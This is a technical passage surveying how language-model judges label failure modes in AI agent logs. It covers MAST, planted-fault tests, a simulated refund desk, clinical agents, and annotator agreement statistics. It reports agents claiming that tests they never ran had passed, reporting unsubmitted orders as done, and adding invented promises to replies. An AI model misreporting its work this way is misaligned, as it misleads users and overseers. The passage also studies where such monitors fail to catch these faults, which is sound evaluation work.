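Cemri and colleagues turned to a judge model because they wanted labels for 1,642 trajectories, and labelling them all by hand would have been slow and costly. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1 the log and the definitions of MAST's 14 modes, and it returned the modes it found with a reason for each. In a second version they added worked examples from runs that people had labelled. They compared both versions with expert labels on held-out runs:

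| Measure | Definitions only | With worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The accuracy figures make the judge look better than it is, because most modes are absent from most runs. The scores imply that the experts marked about 16% of the possible labels as present, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been about 84% accurate. The test was also small, with 21 trajectories in the experts' labelled collection. That allows at most 294 yes-or-no decisions and about 47 faults to find, so the gain in recall amounts to about seven more faults.

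The held-out runs came from the same studies in which the team refined the definitions. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for two agent systems that were new to the taxonomy, but they describe that round as human labelling, so it isn't evidence about the judge.

The judge cost about $1.80 per trajectory on average. The price depended mostly on log length and ranged from $0.37 for AppWorld runs to $4.14 for runs of OpenManus, a general-purpose agent system. At those rates, labelling the whole collection cost roughly $2,900.

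### Newer judges

Later studies replaced o1 but often kept MAST's modes or the nine-mode terminal version. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) studied a cheap agent that can consult a stronger model, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label more than 1,600 failed runs with the 14 modes. Because the judge belonged to the same model family as the advisor, the researchers checked 40 runs by hand, and they agreed with the judge's choice of main failure in 35. They agreed on 10 out of 10 runs for the cheap agent working alone and 7 out of 10 for the paper's proposed consulting method, though with ten runs each the difference could be chance.

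Sowietzki and colleagues report their judge's 87.5% alongside o1's 94% accuracy, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 87.5% is how often their judge picked the same mode out of 14 as a person did, while the 94% also counts every absent mode that o1 left unflagged.

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search 1,828 multi-agent runs, 1,048 of them from MAST's collection, for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome. The table compares these judges with those from the studies described earlier.

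| Study | Judge model | Runs labelled | Labels per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | o1 | Passed and failed | Any of 14 modes |
| *CLI-Universe* | GPT-5.4 in Codex | Failed | Exactly one of nine modes |
| *CocoaBench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Failed | Any of nine categories |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Passed and failed | Any number of errors, each tied to a step |
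| Sowietzki and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Failed | One main mode, plus any others present |
| Sandha and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Passed and failed | Any of nine modes |

### The November 2026 terminal-agent judge

Sandha and colleagues describe their pipeline step by step:

1. They took three runs of each of three versions of Nemotron-3.5 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and kept every task that at least one of the nine runs had failed. Comparing only failed runs would have been unfair to the best version, whose failures come from harder tasks. This left 59 tasks, or 58 after the judge declined one.
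2. They removed the hidden reasoning from each log, numbered every action turn and shortened the rest.
3. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the task, the harness's instructions to the agent, the shortened log, the nine definitions, written conventions for doubtful cases and worked examples. For failed runs they added which tests had failed.
4. The judge decided all nine modes in one call and cited the turns behind each label.
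5. A program checked that the cited turns exist.

The judge model labelled 521 trajectories, and the researchers labelled none by hand. They relied on the Terminal-Bench team's validation of its own judge against people, and on two consistency checks. But that team used a separate call for each failure mode, so its validation only partly applies here.

### What the judge reads

Shortening a log can remove evidence that the judge needs. *CocoaBench* kept only the first 500 characters of a web page's text, the first 300 of its HTML, and the first 600 of the results of most other actions. Suppose a judge read the order run under these limits. If "page 1 of 2" stood at the bottom of a long list, the cut would remove the only sign that the agent had stopped early. If the agent had looked up C, but the shipping status came after the items and the address, the cut would remove the status, and a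 careful judge would flag it as unchecked even though the agent had checked it.

Sandha and colleagues trimmed ordinary turns to their beginning and end, and dropped long waits. They left three parts almost uncut: where the agent first said it was done, where it wrote its output, and the last turns. This suits labelling early stopping, because much of the evidence is near the end. It is riskier for labelling skipped checks, because the lookup that shows the agent did check can be anywhere before the action. Annotators should at least mark their own cuts in the log. Otherwise a judge can't tell these cuts from output that the harness cut before the agent saw it.

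*CocoaBench* also removed all screenshots, yet 29% of the failure labels for the six models it ran in its own harness concern visual grounding, meaning the agent misread or overlooked something on the screen. The judge had to infer these faults from the agent's text and the expected answer.

Including the agent's hidden reasoning may mislead the judge. The reasoning may contain a plan to check a fact, or a mistaken claim that the agent has checked it, and the judge could accept either as a check. Sandha and colleagues removed the reasoning because the taxonomy refers to what the agent states and does.

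In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that monitor industrial equipment. Its prompt has fields for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate field for tool results. In one of their runs, an anomaly-detection tool returned nothing for a chiller's water flow, but the last agent reported finding anomalies. A judge can recognise that fault only if its input includes the empty result.

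### Definitions and examples

If one definition covers several faults, the judge will give them the same label. Badave and colleagues' prompt has a "procedural" category for an agent that skips necessary steps, stops early, or claims success without completing the required reasoning. This category combines unverified actions with premature terminations, so a count of procedural faults can't show how common either one is.

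The researchers compared the judge's labels with those of human reviewers who had not seen them. Of 224 runs, the judge flagged 104 for procedural faults and the reviewers flagged 95, with 78 flagged by both. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the judge raised 26 false alarms and missed 17 faults, so the labels disagreed on 43 runs even though the totals differed by only nine. Across all categories, the judge flagged 79.1% of runs and the reviewers 68.3%, even though the prompt listed examples of what not to flag, such as an honest report of a limitation.

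Narrower definitions give the judge something specific to look for. In AdaMAST, Cemri and colleagues use models to derive codes from a system's logs, then turn each code into a criterion for the judge. One criterion for terminal tasks covers agents that fail to notice that a service did not start. However, such a list covers only faults that resemble those in earlier logs.

Worked examples helped o1 considerably, but they may also lead a judge to look for close matches and miss other forms of the same fault. For unverified actions, the examples should include an agent that learned the fact by an unusual route, such as reading an order's status from a list. Otherwise, the judge may require a particular tool call, as a badly written rule would.

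### One call or many

A separate call for each failure mode lets the researchers give detailed instructions for it, but the judge must read the log once per mode. Asking repeatedly whether the run has a fault may also make the judge more likely to say yes. In the AdaMAST experiment described earlier, a judge that went through the codes one by one predicted failure too often. With a single call, the judge reads the log once and can compare similar modes directly, but it may merge them or label only the most obvious ones.

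A judge can also work through the modes in order and assign a single label, but the label can then depend on the order. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) tested this on the reasoning transcripts of twelve models in eleven languages. More than one category applied in 50.1% of the failures. Swapping two of the judge's tests changed the apparent most common category for eleven of the twelve models. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures labelled "collapse" varied by fifty percentage points. These transcripts were not agent logs, but the same thing could happen with the order run. A judge that tests for early stopping before skipped checks would label that run a premature termination, and one that tests in the opposite order would label it an unverified action.

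### What the judge knows about the outcome

If researchers tell a judge model that a run failed, it may treat any skipped check in the log as the cause. But successful runs often contain errors too. Huang and colleagues found at least one local error in 54.3% of successful runs, compared with 75.2% of failed ones.

The *CocoaBench* prompt states that the agent has failed and includes the expected answer, which can determine whether stopping early was the fault. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to read a dashboard and report which month had the highest profit margin and in which year margins varied most. It submitted only "May, 26.0%", which *CocoaBench* describes as correct but incomplete. In another example, the same harness gives the same answer to the same task, but the expected answer is March, and *CocoaBench* classifies the run as a failure to look at the rendered page.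 The two examples can't both be right about the month, and the label depends on which one is.

Sandha and colleagues withheld the outcome of passed runs from the judge, so that it could not label a run clean just because the run had passed. For failed runs, they showed the judge which tests had failed. To measure the effect of revealing the outcome, they had the judge label 20 failed runs again without it, and 93% of the judge's decisions stayed the same.

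This is less reassuring than it sounds. Twenty runs with nine modes each make 180 decisions, so about 13 changed. The original model's runs average just under two labels each, so 20 runs would have about 37, and probably more because these runs had failed. About 13 changes is a lot for so few labels. Some may be ordinary variation, since a judge can give different answers to the same prompt, and the study did not repeat the labelling with the outcome included.

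The design also makes passed and failed runs harder to compare, because the judge had more information about the failed ones. The released model passed 91 of its 174 runs and the original model passed 79. The judge's extra information about failed runs could therefore explain part of the difference in the share of runs with no fault (23.0% for the released model and 15.5% for the original). The fall in repeated steps is firmer evidence of a real change, because it also appears among passed runs, where the judge never knew the outcome.

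In one analysis of MAST's labels, Cemri and colleagues did not tell o1 which runs had succeeded. For two software-writing systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, o1 labelled about 5% of failed runs and no successful runs as prematurely terminated. It found missing or incomplete verification in 10% of both successful and failed ChatDev runs, and in 16.7% of successful and 5.6% of failed MetaGPT runs. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 30 runs per system, so each nonzero figure represents one or two runs.

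A judge that doesn't see the outcome can miss early stops. In the order run, for example, the log doesn't show that order D was still open. Researchers could first have the judge label the log alone, then give it the outcome only for labels that need it. They would then know which labels depend only on the log.

### Leaning toward or against a label

*CocoaBench* instructs the judge to lean toward including a category, which raises the counts because every partial match adds a label. An agent that misread a result, looped for a while and then gave up could receive three labels. The judge returns only a list of codes, which a program can read easily, but without reasons or step numbers, nobody can later identify and remove the weak matches.

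Huang and colleagues took the opposite approach, preferring to miss some errors rather than raise false alarms. Their prompt tells the judge to report only clear errors, with a confidence rating for each, and to return an empty list if it finds none. Two people audited 45 runs. Of the 73 reported errors that both reviewed, each independently kept 64, and they jointly rejected none. They also found 21 errors that the judge had missed, five of which both had spotted.

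Many of the missed errors were unverified actions. In long software logs, agents reported that tests they had never run had passed, or carried on as if an edit had been applied when the code had not changed. Finding these errors requires comparing a claim with evidence much earlier in the log. A judge given a cautious prompt may therefore undercount skipped checks more than it undercounts visible errors such as malformed tool calls.

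### Cited evidence

Asking for citations makes a judge's labels easier to check. Sandha and colleagues' validator catches labels that cite nonexistent turns, but it can't check whether a real turn supports the label. Huang and colleagues' judge gives the step and a short excerpt, but their prompt also allows a close paraphrase, which a program can't match against the log.

A skipped check is hard to cite because it isn't in the log. The judge can cite the action and name what is missing before it. For step 6 of the order run, the record could look like this:

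```
label:    unverified action
step:     6
quote:    "cancel_order(C)"
missing:  order_status(C) before step 6
```

A program can check that step 6 exists and contains the quoted call, then search the earlier steps for any result that gives the status of C. This uses the required-order rule from earlier to test a label instead of producing one. For the early stop, the judge could cite "page 1 of 2" in step 2 and name the missing request for the next page.

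### Variation between runs

Label rates can differ quite a lot between runs of the same model. Across three runs of the original Nemotron model on the 58 tasks, the share of trajectories with a verification fault ranged from 51.7% to 62.1% (30 to 36 trajectories). Weak verification ranged from 20.7% to 32.8%, and premature termination from 12.1% to 19.0%. The released model's average rate of verification faults, 59.8%, is higher than the original's 57.5% but well within the original's range, and Sandha and colleagues treat the rate as unchanged.

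These ranges include variation in what the agent does on each attempt at a task, and the judge may also label similar behaviour differently. Sandha and colleagues can't separate the two, because the judge labelled each log only once, apart from the 20 failed runs. Measuring the judge's variation requires giving it the same logs repeatedly, as Smyth and colleagues did for OverclaimBench. To find mistakes that a judge makes every time, researchers also test judges on pairs of logs, one with a planted fault and one without.

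### Several judges on the same logs

Another way to test a judge is to compare its labels with those of other models. Huang and colleagues had GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro label 90 of the runs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already labelled. At least three of the four judges found each of 174 errors, and all four found 81 of them. Gemini found 157 of the 174, or 90.2%.

That figure is high partly because Gemini was one of the four voters. Exactly three of the four judges found each of the other 93 errors. If the misses were spread evenly, each judge would have missed about 23 and found 87% of the 174. Gemini found 157, which is only slightly better. Those 157 make up only 69.2% of everything Gemini flagged. At most one other judge flagged each of the remaining 70 or so.

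The judges agreed most on errors with explicit evidence in the log, such as malformed tool arguments or a failed action that the agent then repaired. They differed mainly in how finely they divided the errors. Claude and GLM labelled more small irregularities and more repetitions of the same mistake, while Gemini and DeepSeek were more selective. A study that used Claude as its judge would probably report more errors than one that used Gemini on the same logs.

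Huang and colleagues suggest grouping repetitions of an error under the step where it began, and keeping the number of judges that found the error as a measure of uncertainty. But agreement between judges can't rule out errors they all miss, and they may all have trouble connecting a claim to evidence far from it in the trajectory.

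## Testing a judge model with planted faults

To measure how often a judge model is wrong, researchers need logs whose true labels they know. They usually use human labels instead, but these are a weak substitute because when a judge and a person disagree about a log, either could be wrong. People also disagree with each other. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators with at least a year's experience of multi-agent systems agreed only moderately on the step where a failure began.

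Many human labels also start from a model's suggestions. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), on failures of search agents, a language model proposed the locations of possible errors, and one person then labelled each case. Qi and colleagues had models label runs first, using details of the failure that the judges under test did not receive. They kept only the 86 runs in which at least two of three people agreed on the critical step. The discarded runs were probably the ambiguous ones, where judges would do worst.

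Even a careful label can mark the wrong step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed coding runs from intermediate steps to see how the agent's chance of success changed. The chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human-labelled steps they tested.

### Planting one fault in a correct run

The alternative is *fault injection*, in which researchers change one thing in a run they know to be correct and replay it, so they know which fault the new run contains and where. Software engineers have long tested their checking tools by seeding programs with known defects. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses the method to label the decisive error in a failed run. If a planted fault turns a successful run into a failed one, that fault is the cause by construction.

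Suppose a correct version of the order run looks up C, cancels it, opens page 2 and cancels D. A researcher deletes the lookup of C and replays the remaining calls. The shop's tool still cancels C, so the new log is missing only that lookup and contains exactly one unverified action. To plant a premature termination, the researcher could remove every step from opening page 2 onward except the final reply.

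Replaying keeps the log consistent because every result after the edit comes from the real tools. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, instead has a language model rewrite one step and leaves the surrounding steps unchanged. Two people then confirm that the altered copy contains the intended fault and the original does not.

### A support desk that allows mistakes

Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk to test judges with replayed faults. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure for refund requests. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility. If the customer is eligible, it must refund exactly the authorised amount. Otherwise, it must escalate the case. In both cases, it must then reply.

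The refund tool doesn't enforce this procedure. It rejects unknown orders, orders already refunded and amounts above the order total, but it issues a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility. This lets a test include a run where the agent skips the check but still issues the right refund.

There are six kinds of request. Two should end in a refund, one at full price and one minus a restocking fee. The other four should be escalated, because the deadline has passed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it. A fixed six-step script handles every request correctly. Mohammadi took 100 of its runs as clean examples and made 300 faulty ones, 50 of each type below, by editing the script's list of calls at one step and replaying the edited list in a fresh copy of the environment.

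| Fault | The edit | Does the reply change? | Is the refund or escalation still right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | Always |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | No | Always |
| Skipped precondition | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | No | Only if no restocking fee applies |
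| Ignored observation | Refunds the full price although the check authorised less | No | Never |
| Premature stop | Ends before the refund or escalation, and promises to get back to the customer | Yes | Never |
| Unsupported claim | Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Always |

The skipped precondition is an unverified action, and the premature stop is a premature termination in which the agent doesn't claim to have finished.

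Five judges labelled all 400 runs. The first is a rule checker, a program with eight rules. The second is Qwen2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, which reads only the customer's request and the final reply. The third uses the same model as a step judge, which reads the whole log and must check each step against the procedure. The fourth is a step judge that uses a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The fifth takes a majority vote over three answers from the Qwen2.5 step judge.

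### Recall without detection

*Paired discrimination*, written Δ, is the judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean runs they came from. For *n* pairs of a faulty run and its clean original,

Δ = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

where *b* counts the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run and *c* those in which it flags only the clean one. A judge that flags every fault and no clean run scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags at random, on average.

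The table shows the share of runs that each judge flagged. The last row covers the 251 faulty runs whose clean originals were among the 100 that the judges labelled.

| Runs | Rule checker | Reply only, 14B | Step judge, 14B | Step judge, 8B | Vote of three, 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong tool | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented argument | 100% | 34% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
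| Skipped precondition | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignored observation | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Premature stop | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 90% |
| Unsupported claim | 0% | 50% | 18% | 100% | 16% |
| Clean runs | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Δ | +0.60 | +0.16 | +0.83 | −0.01 | +0.81 |

Deleting an eligibility check leaves the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge, which sees no tool calls, reads the same text for the faulty run and its clean original. It gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 pairs where the reply was unchanged, so its discrimination on the four fault types in those pairs is zero. Its 74% recall on skipped eligibility checks therefore doesn't show that it can detect them.

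The judge's recall on each type of fault reflects how often it flags the kinds of reply in which that fault occurs. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of the 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of the 16 clean runs on orders already refunded, and none of the other 50 clean runs. Wrong-tool and invented-argument faults occur in all six kinds of request, and the judge's 34% recall on them is close to the 33% of clean runs it flagged. Skipped preconditions occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flags most of those replies whether or not the run is faulty.

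In October 2026, Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Although the judge's input had not changed, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination was still zero.

Separating serious faults from harmless ones doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of the others. The 84% overstates how well it detects serious faults, because 55 of its 105 flags on them were on runs whose replies were identical to the clean ones. Paired with their clean originals, the serious faults score +0.39 and the others +0.05, entirely because of premature stops and unsupported claims, the two types that change the reply.

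### Judges that read every step

The 14B step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. It differs from the reply-only judge in both its input and its instructions, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply had essentially no discrimination on these faults. A judge shown every step but told to report a fault only if the reply gave it reason to still reached a discrimination of +0.69, and flagged every refund that the agent made without the check or for the wrong amount. For skipped checks, the judge's input mattered more than its instructions.

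The step judge rarely compared the reply with the log. In one run the agent claimed in its reply that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the log contains no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented promises in the test, it always caught the one about a voucher, but it caught the other three once in 42 runs. Annotators who need to know whether completion claims are true should therefore check them separately.

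A judge can also detect a premature stop but mislabel it. The step judge flagged 48 of the 50 premature stops but labelled only 14 of them as such. It labelled 17 as unsupported claims and 11 as skipped preconditions. A count based on its labels would have included less than a third of the premature stops. The judge also often named a step that didn't exist, partly because the missing action would have come after the end of the log.

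The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its 99% recall, the highest in the table, is not evidence that it can detect faults. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, which shows that the log influenced its answer, though not its decision to flag. The test used one small model with one prompt, so it doesn't show whether a better prompt would stop the judge from flagging clean runs.

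Voting over three samples tripled the compute used by the 14B step judge without measurably improving its results. In most runs where the judge missed an unsupported claim, all three samples had passed the run.

### Rules that fit the script too closely

The rule checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types, because no rule covers the order of the tools or the text of the reply. Its lack of false alarms means little, since the script that produced the clean runs always follows the rules.

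Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact sequence of calls. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and flagged no clean run. On runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original checker had passed. In 25 of these the agent escalated more than once, in 17 it escalated without checking eligibility, and in 2 it looked up the customer twice. A looser version that allowed extra calls still flagged the 17. The written procedure requires the eligibility check before the agent moves money, and escalating does not move money, so many of these flags are arguably false. The test on planted faults could not reveal this because every clean run in it followed the same script.

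### What zero false alarms in 100 runs allows

In ordinary logs most runs don't contain a given fault, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong labels. Precision, the share of flagged runs that are really faulty, depends on the judge's recall *s*, its false-alarm rate *f* and the share of faulty runs *p*:

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The 14B step judge had a recall of 85.7% and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is 3.6%, because a judge with that rate would still raise no false alarms in 100 clean runs 2.5% of the time.

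Suppose 5% of 10,000 runs are faulty. The judge would flag about 428 of the 500 faulty runs. With no false alarms, its precision would be 1.00. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, it would flag about 344 of the 9,500 clean runs, and its precision would fall to 0.55. The test results are consistent with both cases. If the judge raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be about 0.37%, and its precision would be at least about 0.92. A script can easily generate clean runs, so a test for rare faults should include many more of them. Researchers can also use these error rates to correct the measured frequency of faults for the judge's mistakes.

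### Planted faults in clinical agents

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied paired discrimination to agents that work with electronic health records. Most of the 193 clean originals were real agent runs that had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule checker, and the rest came from scripts. Ghafouri planted 416 faults of eight types and had six open-weight models judge the results.

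When the judges saw only the final answer, their discrimination was about zero on faults that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged more than half of the clean runs. The table shows how these results changed when the judges saw more evidence but received the same instruction to check each step.

| What the judges saw | Δ, answer unchanged | Clean runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
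| Tool calls as well | 0.46 | 39% |
| Tool results as well | 0.81 | 7% |

Adding the agent's written reasoning brought no further gain overall, and made judges worse at noticing a misreported clinical value.

One planted fault deletes the laboratory test that must come before an order. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs with this fault, the rule checker flagged all of them, and the judge models caught 95% on average when given the whole log. In another planted fault, the agent never submits a required order but usually still reports it as done. The judge models caught 80% of these runs.

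These high rates for skipped checks are surprising because a missing step is hard to cite. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that judges of clinical notes have trouble with omissions. A panel confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses the judges reported, but only 6.1% of the omissions. Listing what a note must contain helped, because the judge could then look for each item. The written procedure gave Mohammadi's judges such a list, which included the eligibility check. A judge of the order run would probably miss more skipped checks unless the shop's policy mentioned shipping status.

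### How hard to make the faults

Detection rates depend heavily on which faults the designer plants. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations of company guidelines in 318 customer-service conversations for *CompliBench*, searching for ones that a judge model failed to notice. GPT-5 detected 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, but judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations.

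In *Time to REFLECT*, the best judges scored the original higher than the altered copy less than 55% of the time. That test is also stricter because the judge scores each version separately and a tie counts as a miss. These figures are most useful for comparing judges on the same faults or for finding types of fault that a judge can't detect. None of them, including the 100% for skipped checks at the support desk, is a general detection rate for a judge.

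### Whether agents make such faults

Mohammadi ran the 14B model as the agent on 60 requests. The rule checker and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all of them premature stops. In the October rerun, the step judge caught only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then stopped, with a reply that reads like a resolution. The planted stops all end with the same promise to get back to the customer, which makes the unfinished work obvious. Step 7 of the order run resembles the stops the judge missed.

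The step judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. All four repeat a call, so they may be real faults that the checker's rules don't cover. If they are false alarms and these rates held in general, precision at a 5% fault rate would be about 0.2, compared with the 0.55 calculated from the scripted runs. Thirteen faulty runs are too few for a firm estimate, and the model was judging its own work. But the planted early stops clearly made the judge look better than it was.

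Planted faults can also leave traces that real ones don't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied Who&When Pro, a large collection of runs with planted errors. They trained a simple word classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. In the two agent systems that record their reasoning, it picked out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, planting the error also made the agent's recorded reasoning stop at that step, so always choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

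Such traces mainly affect judges trained on planted faults. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, models fine-tuned on the collection lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not fine-tuned on it, lost at most 9. Planted faults are a more reliable test for general-purpose judges than for judges trained on similar data.

The mix of planted and natural failures can change which method looks best. On AFTraj, a collection with 108 planted and 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that reads one turn at a time both found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the difference between planted and natural results may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures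 were planted.

Other evidence suggests that planted faults look realistic to people. In *CORRECT* (2025), people could not reliably tell planted errors from natural ones, and mistook 47.1% of the runs with planted errors for natural failures. *Aegis* (2025) compared text embeddings of its planted failures with those of failures from MAST and Who&When, and found heavy overlap. Neither test rules out telltale signs like those in Who&When Pro, since a classifier can use word patterns that a human reader doesn't notice and that barely affect the overall meaning.

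Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, propose five conditions for accepting planted faults as evidence:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. A simple method that looks only for traces of the editing can't find it.
3. Faulty and clean runs remain similar overall.
4. The labels don't depend on any detector under test.
5. People confirm that the fault is real.

Neither of the researchers' two sets of planted faults met all five conditions. In one set, the edit that planted each fault left a marker that a simple program detected perfectly.

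Human labels are still useful for checking whether judges' results on planted faults predict anything beyond those faults. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) compared two sets of automatically generated tests for judges that check whether a text is faithful to its source. One set ranked 11 judge models in much the same order as human-labelled data did, with a rank correlation of 0.852, while the other set's ranking had a correlation of only 0.100.

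## Agreement between annotators

Ordinary logs, unlike logs with planted faults, have no known labels, so researchers rely on people to label them. They usually defend these labels by showing that several annotators agreed. In studies of agent logs, chance-corrected agreement ranges from slightly below zero to 0.91. Some of this spread comes from how rare the label is, which runs the researchers kept, and what the annotators saw before they started, rather than from how well they read the logs.

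### Cohen's kappa and rare faults

Two annotators who label runs at random will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If one annotator says "yes" to a share *a* of the runs and the other to a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

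Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 runs contains a certain fault, and the fault is common:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator: yes | 47 | 3 |
| First annotator: no | 3 | 47 |

They agree on 94 runs. Each says "yes" half the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88. Now suppose the fault is rare:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
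| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator: yes | 4 | 3 |
| First annotator: no | 3 | 90 |

They again agree on 94 runs, but each says "yes" to only seven, so *p*ₑ is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / 0.13 = 0.54.

Premature termination can easily be this rare. In the ChatDev and MetaGPT runs described earlier, o1 found it in about 5% of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones. Two annotators who nearly always answer "no" will agree on most runs even if they read none of them. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so the 90 runs that neither annotator flagged add little to it. It depends mostly on the ten runs that at least one of them flagged, and they agree on only four of those.

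Kappa depends on how common a fault is, so kappas for common and rare faults are hard to compare. Suppose each annotator mislabels 3% of runs, independently of the other and whether or not the fault is present. Their expected kappa is 0.88 if half the runs contain the fault, but 0.54 if only 4% do, although the annotators are equally careful in both cases. The lower kappa is still a useful warning, because about 43% of each annotator's flags would be wrong in the second case, compared with 3% in the first. Publishing the full two-by-two table for each label lets readers see how often each annotator applied it and how often they disagreed.

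The studies below use two related measures, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss' kappa applies the same kind of correction to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing labels.

### MAST's 0.88 and 0.79

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, an average from "the final rounds" of labelling. By then, the three annotators had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions after each earlier round. Someone who had only the written definitions would probably agree with them less often.

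Each round also covered only five trajectories. A fault that occurs in 7% of runs will be missing from five randomly chosen runs about 70% of the time. Average agreement over 14 modes can therefore be high even if the annotators had few chances to disagree about premature termination.

Cemri and colleagues' other figure, the 0.79 on systems that were new to the taxonomy, is best read as agreement between people, because their more specific description, later in the paper, is of a human labelling round. The introduction gives the figure right after the calibration of the o1 judge, in the same sentence, which makes it look like the judge's agreement with people.

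The 0.79 is a better guide than the 0.88 to how MAST would work for other researchers, because it was measured with the final definitions on new systems. It probably rests on only six runs, though, since the released set of human-labelled trajectories from the agreement rounds contains 21 runs and the first three rounds used 15 of them.

### AgentRx's 0.89

Barke and colleagues had three annotators label the same 30 failed runs. Cohen's kappa is defined for two annotators, so they calculated it for each pair and reported a mean of 0.89. The three values were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. With 30 runs, one changed label moves a pair's kappa by roughly 0.04, so the differences between these values amount to only one or two runs.

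AgentRx's 0.89 is close to MAST's figure, but the task was different. An AgentRx annotator picks one of nine categories for the whole run, while a MAST annotator makes 14 separate yes-or-no decisions. The timing also differs. Barke and colleagues used the disagreements to refine their definitions afterwards, so the 0.89 reflects the earlier wording. The study has no counterpart to MAST's 0.79, because all 30 runs came from the three settings that had shaped the categories and none from the 45 runs that the researchers used to see whether the categories carried over to other systems.

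### Agreement on the step and on the kind of error

Annotators tend to agree less when they have to identify exactly where a long run went wrong, and even less when they have to classify the error. Qi and colleagues had three people label each failed run. The runs came from τ²-bench (29 steps on average) and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro (120 steps on average). The annotators recorded the critical step, the phase of work in which the error occurred (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification), and what the error contradicted (the task, the earlier history or the same step).

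| Label | τ²-bench: Fleiss' kappa | τ²-bench: pairs agreeing | SWE-Bench Pro: Fleiss' kappa | SWE-Bench Pro: pairs agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical step | 0.91 | 91.2% | 0.67 | 66.7% |
| Phase of work | 0.73 | 84.0% | 0.42 | 61.8% |
| What the error contradicted | 0.41 | 68.9% | 0.38 | 52.4% |

For the critical step, kappa is almost the same as raw agreement, because two people picking at random from dozens of steps would rarely pick the same one. Chance agreement is much higher for the last label. On τ²-bench, nearly all the errors contradict either the task or the history, in almost equal numbers, so two people guessing would agree about half the time, and 68.9% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.41.

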